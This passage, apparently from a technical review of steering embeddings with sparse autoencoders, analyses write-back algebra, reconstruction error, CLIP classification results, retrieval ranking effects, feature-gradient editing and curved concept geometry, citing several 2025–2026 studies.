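| CUB-200, ViT-B/32 | 51.76 | 48.08 | 49.41 | 52.69 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/16 | 55.06 | 51.43 | 53.28 | 56.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 56.64 | 36.33 | 39.49 | 58.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 61.08 | 54.84 | 58.81 | 62.92 |

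Reconstruction alone lowered accuracy in all six cases, so the SAEs were losing information that the classifier needed, even though they reconstructed the embeddings fairly well. Their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, ranged from about 0.12 to 0.30. Accuracy fell most for Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, by 20.31 points. Amplifying the reconstruction recovered only 3.16 of those points, while VS2 scored 1.50 points above plain CLIP.

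This is good evidence for difference write-back, although the comparison isn't fully controlled. Amplified reconstruction always used a gain of 1.5. VS2 did best on CIFAR-100 with λ = 2.1 and γ = 1.5, which gives α = 1.05, and amplified reconstruction would need a gain of 2.05 to amplify the signal as much. This difference in strength could explain part of the 1.83-point gap on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, but it is much less likely to explain the 18.65-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet.

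Another experiment may show directly that the missing part contains class information. When Chatzoudis and colleagues set the most active latents to zero, accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell to 1.71% on CIFAR-100 and 16.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. If they had removed every active latent and used replacement write-back, every image's embedding would have become the same vector b, and accuracy would have been 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Some information about the images therefore survived, either because the edit left some latents active or because they used difference write-back, which keeps whatever the SAE missed. The second explanation would fit the much higher accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, where reconstruction lost the most.

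### Would subtracting the average work as well?

Proposition 3.1 explains why difference write-back does less damage than replacement. It doesn't explain why amplifying all the latents should improve on plain CLIP. With perfect reconstruction, the steered embedding is

x + α(x − b) = (1 + α)(x − ρb), where ρ = α/(1 + α)

This formula contains no latents. The classifier uses only an embedding's direction, so the edit is equivalent to subtracting a fixed fraction ρ of b from every embedding. If b is the average embedding, this moves each embedding away from the average, which doesn't require an SAE.

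The obvious control is to subtract part of the mean from the original embeddings, but Chatzoudis and colleagues do not report this for VS2. They compare VS2 with SpLiCE, which describes pictures using a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 concepts. SpLiCE is a weak baseline because it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 55.57% with ViT-B/32.

Amplifying a reconstruction leaves the relative error unchanged and uses the same latents in the same proportions. The direction changes only because b has less weight. A gain of 1.5 turns x̂ into 1.5(x̂ − b/3), so it has the same effect as subtracting a third of b. In their results for the two kinds of reconstruction, this change alone raised accuracy in all six cases, by 1.33 to 4.47 points. VS2 improved on plain CLIP by 0.93 to 4.12 points, so subtracting part of b could plausibly account for most or all of its gains.

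Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, tested almost exactly the missing control. CLIP's training rewards it for scoring a picture's own caption above the captions of other pictures, but an ordinary similarity score at test time ignores those other captions. Zhou and colleagues approximated the mismatched examples by their means, μ_x for images and μ_t for text. Averaging the image and text versions of this correction leads to the score

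(x − ½μ_x) · (t − ½μ_t)

The method therefore subtracts half the mean. At the best setting for VS2 on CIFAR-100, ρ is 1.05/2.05, or 0.51, which is nearly the same fraction.

With means estimated from 100 unlabelled samples, this method changed the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 as follows:

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Half the mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
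| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.6 | 57.5 |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Flowers 102 | 62.1 | 62.7 |

On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues' method gained 1.6 points, compared with 3.45 for VS2 with the same encoder. The SAE may explain VS2's larger gain, but the baselines differ by almost three points, so the set-ups were not the same. Unlike VS2, Zhou and colleagues' method also changes the text embeddings. Running both methods in one set-up would show how much the latents add.

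### What a shift away from the average does to the classes

Subtracting part of b affects some classes more than others. If the classifier compares an embedding directly with the caption embedding t_c of each class c, the ranking of classes for a given picture depends on

x · t_c − ρ(b · t_c)

The second term is the same for every picture. It lowers the scores of classes whose captions resemble the average picture and favours the rest.

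Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) studied an offset of the same form in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*. CLIP's images and captions occupy separate regions of the embedding space, and a common correction moves the two groups closer along the line between their means. They applied it to ten datasets at 21 strengths, including negative ones that moved the groups apart. As the groups moved closer, average accuracy rose and then fell. At the best strengths, 3,487 images changed from wrong to right and 1,556 from right to wrong. At the worst, 33,804 changed from right to wrong, and the five most common new labels in each dataset accounted for an average of 67% of these changes.

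The offset largely predicted which classes would attract these errors. At the highest strength, the rank correlation between a class's offset and the number of predictions it gained averaged 0.80. Subtracting the offset from the scores reduced the concentration on all datasets and recovered some of the lost accuracy on most of them. This is good evidence that the offset was a cause, and it suggests why pushing embeddings away from their average helps only up to a point.

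A fixed offset could also explain a result that Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute to sparse features. VS2 raised accuracy on "tractor" from 55% to 80%, on "man" from 53% to 74%, and on "woman" from 57% to 71%. CLIP had often confused these classes with "lawn mower", "boy" and "girl". Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that sparse steering separates similar classes, but an offset that favours "man" over "boy" would also move borderline pictures from "boy" to "man", and it would lower accuracy on "boy" somewhat. VS2 did lower accuracy on some classes, although the largest losses were generally smaller than the largest gains. Comparing each class's gain with b · t_c would help distinguish the two explanations.

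Changing the size of the SAE gives mixed evidence. Accuracy stayed between 64.1% and 64.6%, as expected if the particular latents hardly mattered. However, the steering vectors from different SAEs had cosine similarities as low as 0.136. If two SAEs shared the same b, equal to the mean, and each had an FVU of 0.28, their vectors for a picture would have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.44. So either the SAEs learned different vectors b, or some of them reconstructed much less accurately, and in both cases the simple account of a push away from one shared average is incomplete.

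### One dial instead of two

Difference write-back depends on λ and γ only through α = λ(γ − 1). This is true with or without reconstruction error, and even if the result is rescaled to a fixed length. Two settings with the same α therefore produce the same embedding, so there is no need to tune both parameters.

Chatzoudis and colleagues instead describe the good settings as a band in which the product λγ is between 2 and 3. The product doesn't determine the edit:

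| λ | γ | λγ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.05 |

The settings in the first row produce no edit, although their product is 3. The last row shows the best setting on CIFAR-100, which is slightly outside the band. Over the limited range of a parameter search, a curve of constant α can look much like a curve of constant λγ, which may be why the product seemed a reasonable summary. One can search the same edits by setting γ to 2 and varying only λ.

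### When reconstruction error is useful

If perfect reconstruction removes the latents from the formula, anything the SAE contributes beyond b must come from its reconstruction error. Reducing that error is therefore desirable only if the error is harmful.

A variant called Prototype-Aligned Sparse Steering (PASS) shows that reconstruction error can help. Its SAE is trained with an extra loss term that pulls each picture's code towards the average code of its class. This requires class labels during training but not when classifying new pictures. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, PASS reached 70.64% accuracy, 6.12 points above VS2. In the other five cases, the difference was between −0.20 and +0.49 points.

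Increasing the weight of the new term made reconstruction worse and classification better:

| Weight | FVU | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 68.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 70.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 70.61 |
| 2.0 | 0.57 | 70.76 |

A likely explanation is that the SAE drops details that distinguish a picture from others in its class. The error then points towards the middle of the class, so adding αε to the embedding helps. Proposition 3.1 correctly describes the error's size relative to the signal, but it doesn't determine whether the error points in a useful direction.

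### Selective steering with similar pictures

Chatzoudis and colleagues also developed VS2++, a selective variant meant to amplify only what distinguishes the correct class. For each picture, it uses a separate image model, DINOv2, to retrieve the 50 most similar training pictures. It divides these into a positive group, whose members appear to share the original picture's class, and a negative group. It then computes the VS2 steering vector of every retrieved picture, averages the vectors within each group, and subtracts the negative average from the positive one. Finally, it adds a multiple of the result to the original picture's embedding.

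The groups depend on the labels of the retrieved pictures. In the realistic version, CLIP supplies pseudo-labels, which are its own guesses. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested the method with true labels, as an upper bound. The last column of the table shows a baseline without an SAE, which subtracts the average CLIP embedding of the negative group from that of the positive group:

| Dataset and encoder | Plain CLIP | VS2++, true labels | VS2++, pseudo-labels | No SAE, pseudo-labels |
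|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.07 | 81.95 | 77.11 | 77.22 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 63.96 | 85.40 | 79.14 | 78.97 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/32 | 51.76 | 58.84 | 52.81 | 47.89 |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/16 | 55.06 | 61.91 | 57.02 | 53.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 56.64 | 73.27 | 72.12 | 74.06 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 61.08 | 81.55 | 76.92 | 76.79 |

True labels gave gains of 6.85 to 21.44 points over plain CLIP, and pseudo-labels gave 1.05 to 16.04. The difference matters most for the bird pictures in CUB-200. With ViT-B/32, CLIP identifies only about half of them correctly, so many of its pseudo-labels are probably wrong, and the gain drops from 7.08 points with true labels to 1.05 with pseudo-labels. Finding useful directions therefore depends on already having a good idea of the class.

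The algebra again raises the question of what the SAE contributes. Each retrieved picture's steering vector is (γ − 1)(x̂ − b). Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels b and leaves

(γ − 1)(average x̂ of the positive group − average x̂ of the negative group)

With perfect reconstruction, this is a multiple of the baseline's steering vector. The CIFAR-100 results are consistent with this, since the two methods' accuracies are within 0.2 points of each other. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, where reconstruction was poorest, the SAE lowered accuracy by 1.94 points. On CUB-200 it raised accuracy by 3.07 and 4.92 points, which suggests that its errors removed some misleading details about the birds. Different steering strengths could also have contributed to these gaps.

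Retrieval itself seems to provide much of the improvement. Blending a picture's embedding with those of similar pictures, without any steering vector, reached 76.43% on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best blend used only the retrieved embeddings.

### When to leave an embedding alone

An SAE can reconstruct some inputs so badly that steering does more harm than good. The May 2026 version of the paper by Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore includes a reliability gate based on FVU. The program steers the embedding if the FVU is low enough and otherwise uses the original CLIP embedding. The gate needs no labels because it only compares the embedding with its reconstruction.

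If b is the mean, the square root of the FVU is the ratio of error to signal under replacement. The middle columns below convert the reported FVUs into these ratios, using α = 1.05 for difference write-back:

| FVU | Error relative to signal, replacement | Error relative to signal, difference | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.23 | +3.56 |
| 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.34 | +3.09 |
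| 1.93 | 1.39 | 0.71 | −2.95 |

Steering helped almost as much at an FVU of 0.44 as at 0.21, but it lowered accuracy at 1.93. An FVU above 1 means that the reconstruction is worse than using the mean. The effect changes sign somewhere between 0.44 and 1.93, but these three values don't show where, so many thresholds in that range would fit them.

A threshold that works for one SAE may not suit another. The PASS SAE with an FVU of 0.57 classified better than the one with an FVU of 0.34, so a strict threshold could reject useful edits.

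The gate's value also depends on its coverage, the share of inputs it allows the program to steer. Coverage is especially important for datasets the SAE has not seen in training. Their average embedding may be far from b, and they may contain properties the SAE has no latents for, so both the reconstruction and the push away from b can be wrong. If 40% of the pictures in a new dataset passed the gate and accuracy on them rose by 3 points, overall accuracy would rise by only 1.2 points. If none passed, the gate would prevent any damage from steering, but the method would have no effect.

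### Reconstruction error is not random noise

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of ε can be predicted from the original vector. This makes it harder to ignore than random error, which would average out over many inputs. They studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 hidden states. They used 150,000 of these to fit linear formulas that predict the error from the original vector, and tested the formulas on the rest.

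A linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error, and a linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. The reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the originals, but this shrinkage was not the main reason the map could predict the error. If the map had only been correcting for shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly along the original vector, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAEs fail to learn large parts of the space.

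This affects whether steering is linear in the input. Write the error as Mx + m + n(x), where M and m are the same for every input and n(x) is the part that no linear map predicts. Scaling every active latent with difference write-back then gives

x + α(x − b) + α(Mx + m) + αn(x)

Everything except the last term, n(x), is one fixed affine map. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, n(x) accounted for about 12% of the variance of the original vectors. At α = 1, it would make up roughly 4% of the variance of the steered vectors, so a single matrix and a constant could reproduce most of the edit without running the SAE. The same isn't true of editing one latent, because that edit is only piecewise affine.

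The predictable part of the error does not average out in the selective variant either. If the positive and negative groups have different average embeddings, M maps that difference to a difference between their average errors. Larger groups reduce random variation but not this bias.

Larger SAEs remove only some of the error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU of SAEs with different numbers of latents but similar sparsity. On this curve, the FVU falls from about 0.31 with 16,000 latents to 0.22 with a million, and would level off at 0.19 as more latents were added. Almost all of the improvement came from the predictable part of the error, while n(x) stayed about the same size. Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens. If CLIP's SAEs behave similarly, a larger SAE may do little to improve the reconstruction of pictures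 that an FVU gate rejects.

Engels and colleagues also tried a better encoder. They kept the decoder directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good code for each vector separately. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed n(x). They then trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. The SAE trained on n(x) reconstructed its input less well, with an FVU of 0.59 compared with 0.54 for the other, and its latents were harder to interpret. They conclude that n(x) probably isn't just a collection of ordinary features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. Both parts of the error, including n(x), worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

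## Do similarity and meaning change in proportion to the step?

A steered embedding is usually an input to another system. A search engine compares it with documents to rank them, a classifier compares it with captions to choose a label, and a text decoder turns it into a sentence. The claim that an edit has a proportional effect refers to these outputs. It holds exactly for a dot product with a fixed query, but not for cosine similarities, rankings or probabilities. Some concepts also lie along curves, so a straight step leads away from any natural embedding.

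### Dot products and cosine similarity

Let q be a fixed query and d a decoder direction, both of length 1. The dot product of the query with the steered embedding x + δd is

q · (x + δd) = q · x + δ(q · d)

This is a straight line in δ with slope q · d. Cosine similarity divides it by the length of the steered embedding, which also changes with δ:

cos(δ) = (q · x + δ(q · d)) / √(‖x‖² + 2δ(x · d) + δ²)

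When δ is very large in either direction, the terms containing δ outweigh the rest, so the original embedding has almost no effect on the ratio. The ratio approaches q · d for positive steps and −(q · d) for negative ones.

The table scales latent 1 of the toy dictionary for x = (2, 0.5), with difference write-back, and compares the result with two queries:

| Gain γ | Steered embedding | Dot product with (1, 0) | Cosine with (1, 0) | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Cosine with (0.6, 0.8) |
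|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.800 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.970 | 1.6 | 0.776 |
| 2 | (4, 0.5) | 4 | 0.992 | 2.8 | 0.695 |
| 3 | (6, 0.5) | 6 | 0.997 | 4.0 | 0.664 |
| 10 | (20, 0.5) | 20 | 1.000 | 12.4 | 0.620 |

For the query (1, 0), each unit of gain adds 2 to the dot product. The cosine similarity rises by 0.022 from gain 1 to gain 2, but by only about 0.004 from gain 2 to gain 3, because the embedding and the query already point in almost the same direction. With replacement write-back, the embedding would be (2γ, 0), so its cosine similarity with this query would be 1 at every positive gain.

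For the query (0.6, 0.8), raising the gain increases the dot product but lowers the cosine similarity from 0.776 towards 0.6, because the first coordinate of (2, 0.5) is already too large relative to the second. The best gain is 0.1875, which gives (0.375, 0.5) and a similarity of exactly 1. A cosine curve of this kind has at most one turning point, so a user who keeps raising a gain may pass the best value, after which similarity falls.

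The slope at δ = 0 determines whether a small step helps:

(q · d − cos(q, x) cos(x, d)) / ‖x‖

For a small step, similarity to the query therefore rises only if d resembles q more than their similarities to x would predict, so a positive q · d is not enough. For the query (1, 0), the slope is about 0.029, which predicts the change well for a step of 0.1. Extending it to a step of 2 would give a cosine similarity of 1.027, which is impossible because the maximum is 1.

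Many systems rescale embeddings to length 1 so that the dot product equals the cosine similarity. Scores grow in proportion to the step if the system steers after rescaling, but level off if it steers before rescaling, as in Visual Sparse Steering.

### Why a ranking changes in jumps

When someone steers a search query, its length affects the score of every document by the same factor and can't change their order. With documents of length 1, the ranking depends only on the dot products x · t + δ(d · t), where t is a document. Each document's score is a straight line in δ, and two documents A and B change places where their lines cross:

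δ = (x · t_A − x · t_B) / (d · t_B − d · t_A)

Nothing happens to their order before or after that point. Suppose the query is (2, 0.5) and the collection contains A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). Scaling latent 1 gives four rankings:

| Gain on latent 1 | Ranking |
|---|---|
| above 0.75 | B, A, C |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | A, B, C |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | A, C, B |
| 0 to 0.125 | C, A, B |

Lowering the gain from 0.76 to 0.74 changes the top result, while raising it from 1 to 100 leaves the ranking unchanged. As the gain falls steadily, document A moves up and then down again, because it overtakes B before C overtakes it. In a large collection, documents overtake each other far more often, but how many places a document moves depends on how many others have similar scores. A document in a crowded part of the collection can fall a hundred places after a step that doesn't move an isolated one.

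If someone steers the documents and leaves the query unchanged, the lengths of the document embeddings change by different factors. Their cosine similarities to the query change nonlinearly with the step, and two documents can swap ranks more than once.

### Steering a literature search

O'Neill and colleagues built a search tool for scientific abstracts that shows a slider for each latent active in the query. Users can also find an inactive latent by its label and add it. To test such edits, they took 50 realistic queries in astronomy and 50 in machine learning. They retrieved the ten closest papers for each query, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They then set one randomly chosen active latent to zero, set an unrelated inactive latent to a value between 0 and 5, and searched again.

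A language model compared the two lists of papers and chose which of five topics the edit had strengthened or weakened. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in ordinary English to make the same change. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the first model's accuracy was about 20% higher for SAE edits than for rewriting.

The researchers varied the size of the upward step but plotted accuracy against the similarity between the old and new queries, not against the step. The results therefore show a better trade-off between changing a query and preserving it, but not whether doubling the step doubles the effect. Each edit also combined a removal with an addition. Edits to whole families of related latents were about as accurate as edits to single latents, but only the removals beat rewriting.

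A separate measurement does use the step. O'Neill and colleagues strengthened inactive latents and weakened active ones by different amounts, and found that the similarity to the original query dropped rapidly once the change exceeded 0.1. The cosine formula produces this kind of curve. For a step at right angles to the embedding, the similarity to the original is

1 / √(1 + δ²/‖x‖²)

A step of 10% of the embedding's length leaves a similarity of 0.995, and steps of 50%, 100% and 200% leave 0.894, 0.707 and 0.447. For small steps, the loss in similarity grows with the square of the step, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the loss. For large steps, the loss levels off.

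The average nonzero activation in the paper's three main SAEs was between 0.05 and 0.13, close to the value of 0.1. Doubling a typical activation would therefore leave the query nearly unchanged, and the edits that clearly altered it were larger than most natural activations. The upper limit of 5 was at least 37 times the average. In the paper's published examples, the highest activations were 0.39 for abstracts and 0.71 for a search query.

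Shin and Kim only set latents to zero, so their example, in which the best match fell from first to ninth place, doesn't show how its rank changed at intermediate gains. Its score must have fallen linearly as the gain went from 1 to 0, apart from a factor for the query's length that all the scores share. It lost each place when another result's score overtook its own, and these crossings could have been spread across the whole range of gains or bunched near one end.

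Their method also decodes the edited code and uses the result as the new query. Unless the original query was also decoded from its code, part of the change in ranking could come from reconstruction error instead of the removed latent. Searching with the decoded version of the unedited code would separate the two effects.

### How far can one latent move an image?

A classifier that matches images to captions adds another nonlinear step when it converts scores into probabilities. It usually uses softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two captions, the first has a probability of 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998 when its score is higher by 2, 4 and 6. Once one caption is well ahead, equal increases in its lead therefore raise its probability by less and less.

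*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures effects on such probabilities. The researchers computed an image's probability for each text in a vocabulary of 5,000, then set one latent to a strength s in every patch of the image and computed the probabilities again. The SAEs were inside the image encoder instead of on its finished embedding, but the main results come from the encoder's last layer.

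The steerability score is the squared change in each text's probability, averaged over images and summed over texts. If a latent moved all the probability onto n texts in equal shares, the score would be about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. The threshold for calling a latent steerable was 0.10, which corresponds to about ten texts.

In this study, effects grew with the strength s, but values above 150 produced no further change. At that strength, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents passed the threshold, and about 100, including one for dragons, put essentially all the probability on one text. Another latent spread its effect over "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other words related to helicopters, and some affected hundreds or thousands of texts.

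These diffuse latents help explain the plateau. If the scores had kept growing in proportion to s, softmax would eventually have put nearly all the probability on the text with the highest score. For many latents, the probability remained spread out even at the maximum, which suggests that the scores had stopped changing, as cosine similarities do. The scores at 150 therefore reflect a latent's limiting effect and are a poor guide to the effect of a gain of 1.5.

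The same researchers also tried to stop text written on an object from misleading the classifier, such as the word "tiger" on a picture of something else. They set 495 of 49,152 latents to zero. This raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.79 on one set of such images, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 and from 0.63 to 0.67 on two others. Measured by gain, the edit was the same size on all three sets (a gain of 0), so the differences depend partly on how close each image already was to the correct label. An image raises accuracy only when the correct caption overtakes the wrong one to rank first.

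Steering had a smaller effect in a test with generated images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered the text embeddings that guide the image generator Stable Diffusion, then used CLIP to compare the images with their prompts. The average cosine similarity between the original images and their prompts was 0.264. Steering lowered it to 0.216, and adding the name of the intended attribute to the prompt raised it to 0.228.

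The increase of 0.012 was statistically significant over 100 pairs of prompts and attributes, but it is only a quarter of the 0.048 drop that steering had caused. The comparison also doesn't include the similarity between the unsteered images and the extended prompts, which is needed as a control because a longer prompt might match any image slightly better. Olson and colleagues report one average result rather than results at different steering strengths, so we can't tell whether a smaller step would have kept more of the original prompt.

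### Searching for an embedding with the desired code

Similarity scores reduce the effect of a step to one number. If the embeddings come from a text autoencoder, which turns sentences into vectors and back, a person can instead read the sentence decoded from the edited vector. In one example, a straight step along a direction for nautical terms turned a sentence about research on knowledge and creative work into one about ships and sailors, but it also replaced most of the original wording.

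Part of this damage occurs because a step along one decoder direction also raises the inputs to other latents. Clamping the latent with difference write-back has the same problem, because it also moves the embedding in a straight line along that direction.

Feature gradients, a technique from 2024, instead searches for an embedding that has the desired code when it goes through the encoder. It has four steps:

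1. Encode x and write down a target code t, which has the desired value for the edited latent and the original values for all the others.
2. Make an ordinary straight step to get a first version of the steered embedding, y.
3. Encode y and calculate ‖enc(y) − t‖², the squared difference between its code and the target.
4. Change y slightly in the direction that reduces this difference, then return to the third step, typically for a few hundred rounds.

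The toy dictionary shows what the correction does. With ReLU and no bias, x = (2, 0.5) has the code (2, 0.5, 1.6). Suppose the aim is to raise latent 1 to 3 and leave the others alone:

| Method | Steered embedding | Code | Squared difference from (3, 0.5, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight step | (3, 0.5) | (3, 0.5, 2.2) | 0.36 |
| Feature gradients, at the optimum | (2.82, 0.26) | (2.82, 0.26, 1.9) | 0.18 |

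The search halves the increase in latent 3, from 0.6 to 0.3. In exchange, latent 1 falls 0.18 short of its target and latent 2 drops by 0.24. No embedding has exactly the target code, because the three latents depend on only two coordinates. Weighting the errors differently would give a different compromise.

The displacement here is (0.82, −0.24) instead of (1, 0). As long as no latent switches on or off, doubling the requested step doubles this displacement. The feature gradients method then takes a straight step in a corrected direction, and that step could be computed once by matrix algebra. The path bends only when the set of active latents changes. Starting with an ordinary step matters because a ReLU latent well below zero doesn't respond to small changes in the embedding, so the search would have no slope to follow unless something switched the latent on first.

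In the nautical example, feature gradients kept more of the sentence's wording and structure. Informal trials suggest that this method works best for narrow edits, such as adding a particular word or number. A straight step is often better for a broad topic or a writing style, because related latents should rise together and the search would keep them from rising.

The search needs hundreds of passes through the encoder, whereas a straight step needs one vector addition. The search also uses the same encoder to guide the edit and to check it, so an encoder error can lead to an embedding with the right code but not the right meaning. Independent evidence, such as the decoded text, is therefore more important for the search than for a straight step.

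O'Neill and colleagues tested a similar method on embeddings of abstracts. They adjusted the code h instead of the embedding to minimise ‖enc(dec(h)) − t‖², and compared the result with simply setting the latent. Over ten rounds, the optimisation reduced the error when switching on a random inactive latent, but not when switching off an active one. This limits the method's usefulness, since removing an unwanted topic is one of the most common edits in search. They also measured the error in the code, not the effect on which papers a search returns.

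### Moving a code towards examples

A more recent method also uses gradients but leaves the encoder out of the loop. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, worked with attention queries, which are vectors that a language model uses to look up information in its context. They have nothing to do with search queries. The researchers encoded these vectors for labelled examples and averaged the codes in each class to get a prototype c_k. For a new code z, they defined the probability of the target class T as

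P_T = exp(−‖z − c_T‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − c_k‖²)

They then moved z repeatedly in the direction that raises log P_T, and decoded the result once this slope was close to zero. The slope has a simple form, because the terms containing z cancel:

2(c_T − Σ_k P_k c_k)

It points from the current weighted average of the prototypes to the target prototype. With two classes, this is always the vector from the other prototype to the target, multiplied by 2(1 − P_T). The code therefore moves along the same straight line as with an ordinary difference in means, and the method only determines the distance, which is shorter for inputs that already fit the target class. With three or more classes, the weights change along the way, so the path can bend.

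In one test, language models had to describe a short, safe or long path through a grid. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared their method with a fixed step between prototypes in the same sparse space:

| Model | Short, safe and long paths, fixed step (% success) | Short, safe and long paths, gradient method (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8, 14.2, 8.2 | 55.5, 15.2, 8.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 35.8, 9.6, 4.9 | 38.9, 10.4, 5.2 |
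| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5, 7.9, 4.8 | 40.4, 9.6, 5.9 |

The gradient method did better by 0.2 to 3.1 points in all nine cases and produced fewer invalid paths in each. With about 3,000 test grids, the smallest gains could be due to chance, but the consistency suggests a small real advantage.

One variant added a penalty for moving far from the original code, in a task where the model had to write feedback at one of six levels of thinking. The penalty kept edits so small that steering often failed, and most outputs stayed at the level the model favoured by default. When asked for that level, the variant produced it about 80% of the time, but its average success rate across all six levels was only 18%, compared with 25% without the penalty.

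The researchers also compared gradient and fixed steps on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true and informative. The gradient method raised Qwen's score from 0.675 to 0.741, compared with 0.708 for the best fixed-step method. It also changed the model's next-word probabilities less than a tenth as much as that fixed-step method did. However, this version worked directly on the dense vectors, without an SAE. The researchers also report only one setting for each method, so the fixed steps may have been too large.

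The search in feature gradients corrects for interactions between latents, but only the prototype method adapts the distance to each input. The prototype method does not correct for interactions. It also never re-encodes its result, so the edited code may differ from the one the encoder would return.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

All these methods assume that moving far enough in a suitable direction gives more of a concept. That makes sense for a property like formality, but not for the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Going from Monday to Thursday means passing Tuesday and Wednesday, and going further eventually leads back to Monday.

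Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the circle. Its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.81 and 1.22 from every day, while neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so the midpoint doesn't clearly represent any day. If the step continues past Thursday, it moves outside the circle and never reaches Friday.

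A latent's decoder direction can create the same problem. Suppose an embedding is at (1, 0) on this circle and a latent points towards (0, 1). Steps of 1, 2 and 4 turn the embedding by 45°, 63° and 76°, while its length grows to 1.41, 2.24 and 4.12. No finite step turns it by 90°. Its cosine similarity with (0, 1) keeps rising towards 1, so someone checking only that score would see improvement while the embedding moves further from anything the model normally produces.

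Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along straight and curved paths. They asked the model questions such as which day is four days after Monday, averaged its hidden states for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the hidden state between each pair of averages in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

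Along the curve, the model's probability shifted from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without steering:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
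|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far as curved ones, which is strong evidence that equal steps don't have equal effects for these concepts. But both paths end at the same average, so the choice of path matters mainly for intermediate values. Fitting the curve also requires labelled examples of the concept and, for these tasks, knowing its order. The experiment used hidden states rather than finished embeddings, so later layers also contributed to the jumps.

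*Curveball Steering* (2026) varies the curvature of artificial data. At a fixed curvature, stronger straight steps moved points further from the surface the data lay on. A nonlinear method did better when the curvature was high. Short steps are therefore safer than long ones even for a curved concept, because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight.

An SAE can cover a curve with several latents, though no single latent represents the whole curve. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent covered its own arc, and SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. Adding latents kept reducing the loss until there were dozens. Scaling one of these latents pushes a point on its arc outwards and barely moves it around the circle. If the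 circle represented the days of the week, changing the day would require lowering one latent while raising its neighbour.

This tiling could also use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where an SAE benefited from dividing one curved concept ever more finely, and an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts. The researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, the SAEs stopped tiling early. In that case, scaling a latent might correspond to a natural change in strength.

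There is some evidence that straight directions are adequate for finished embeddings. O'Neill and colleagues projected abstracts onto families of related latents, such as a broad topic and its subtopics, to look for circles or other curved shapes. They found none and concluded that the families form flat subspaces. However, they checked only latents that tend to be active together. Latents that each cover one arc of a circle may seldom be active together unless their arcs are adjacent, so the search could have missed them.

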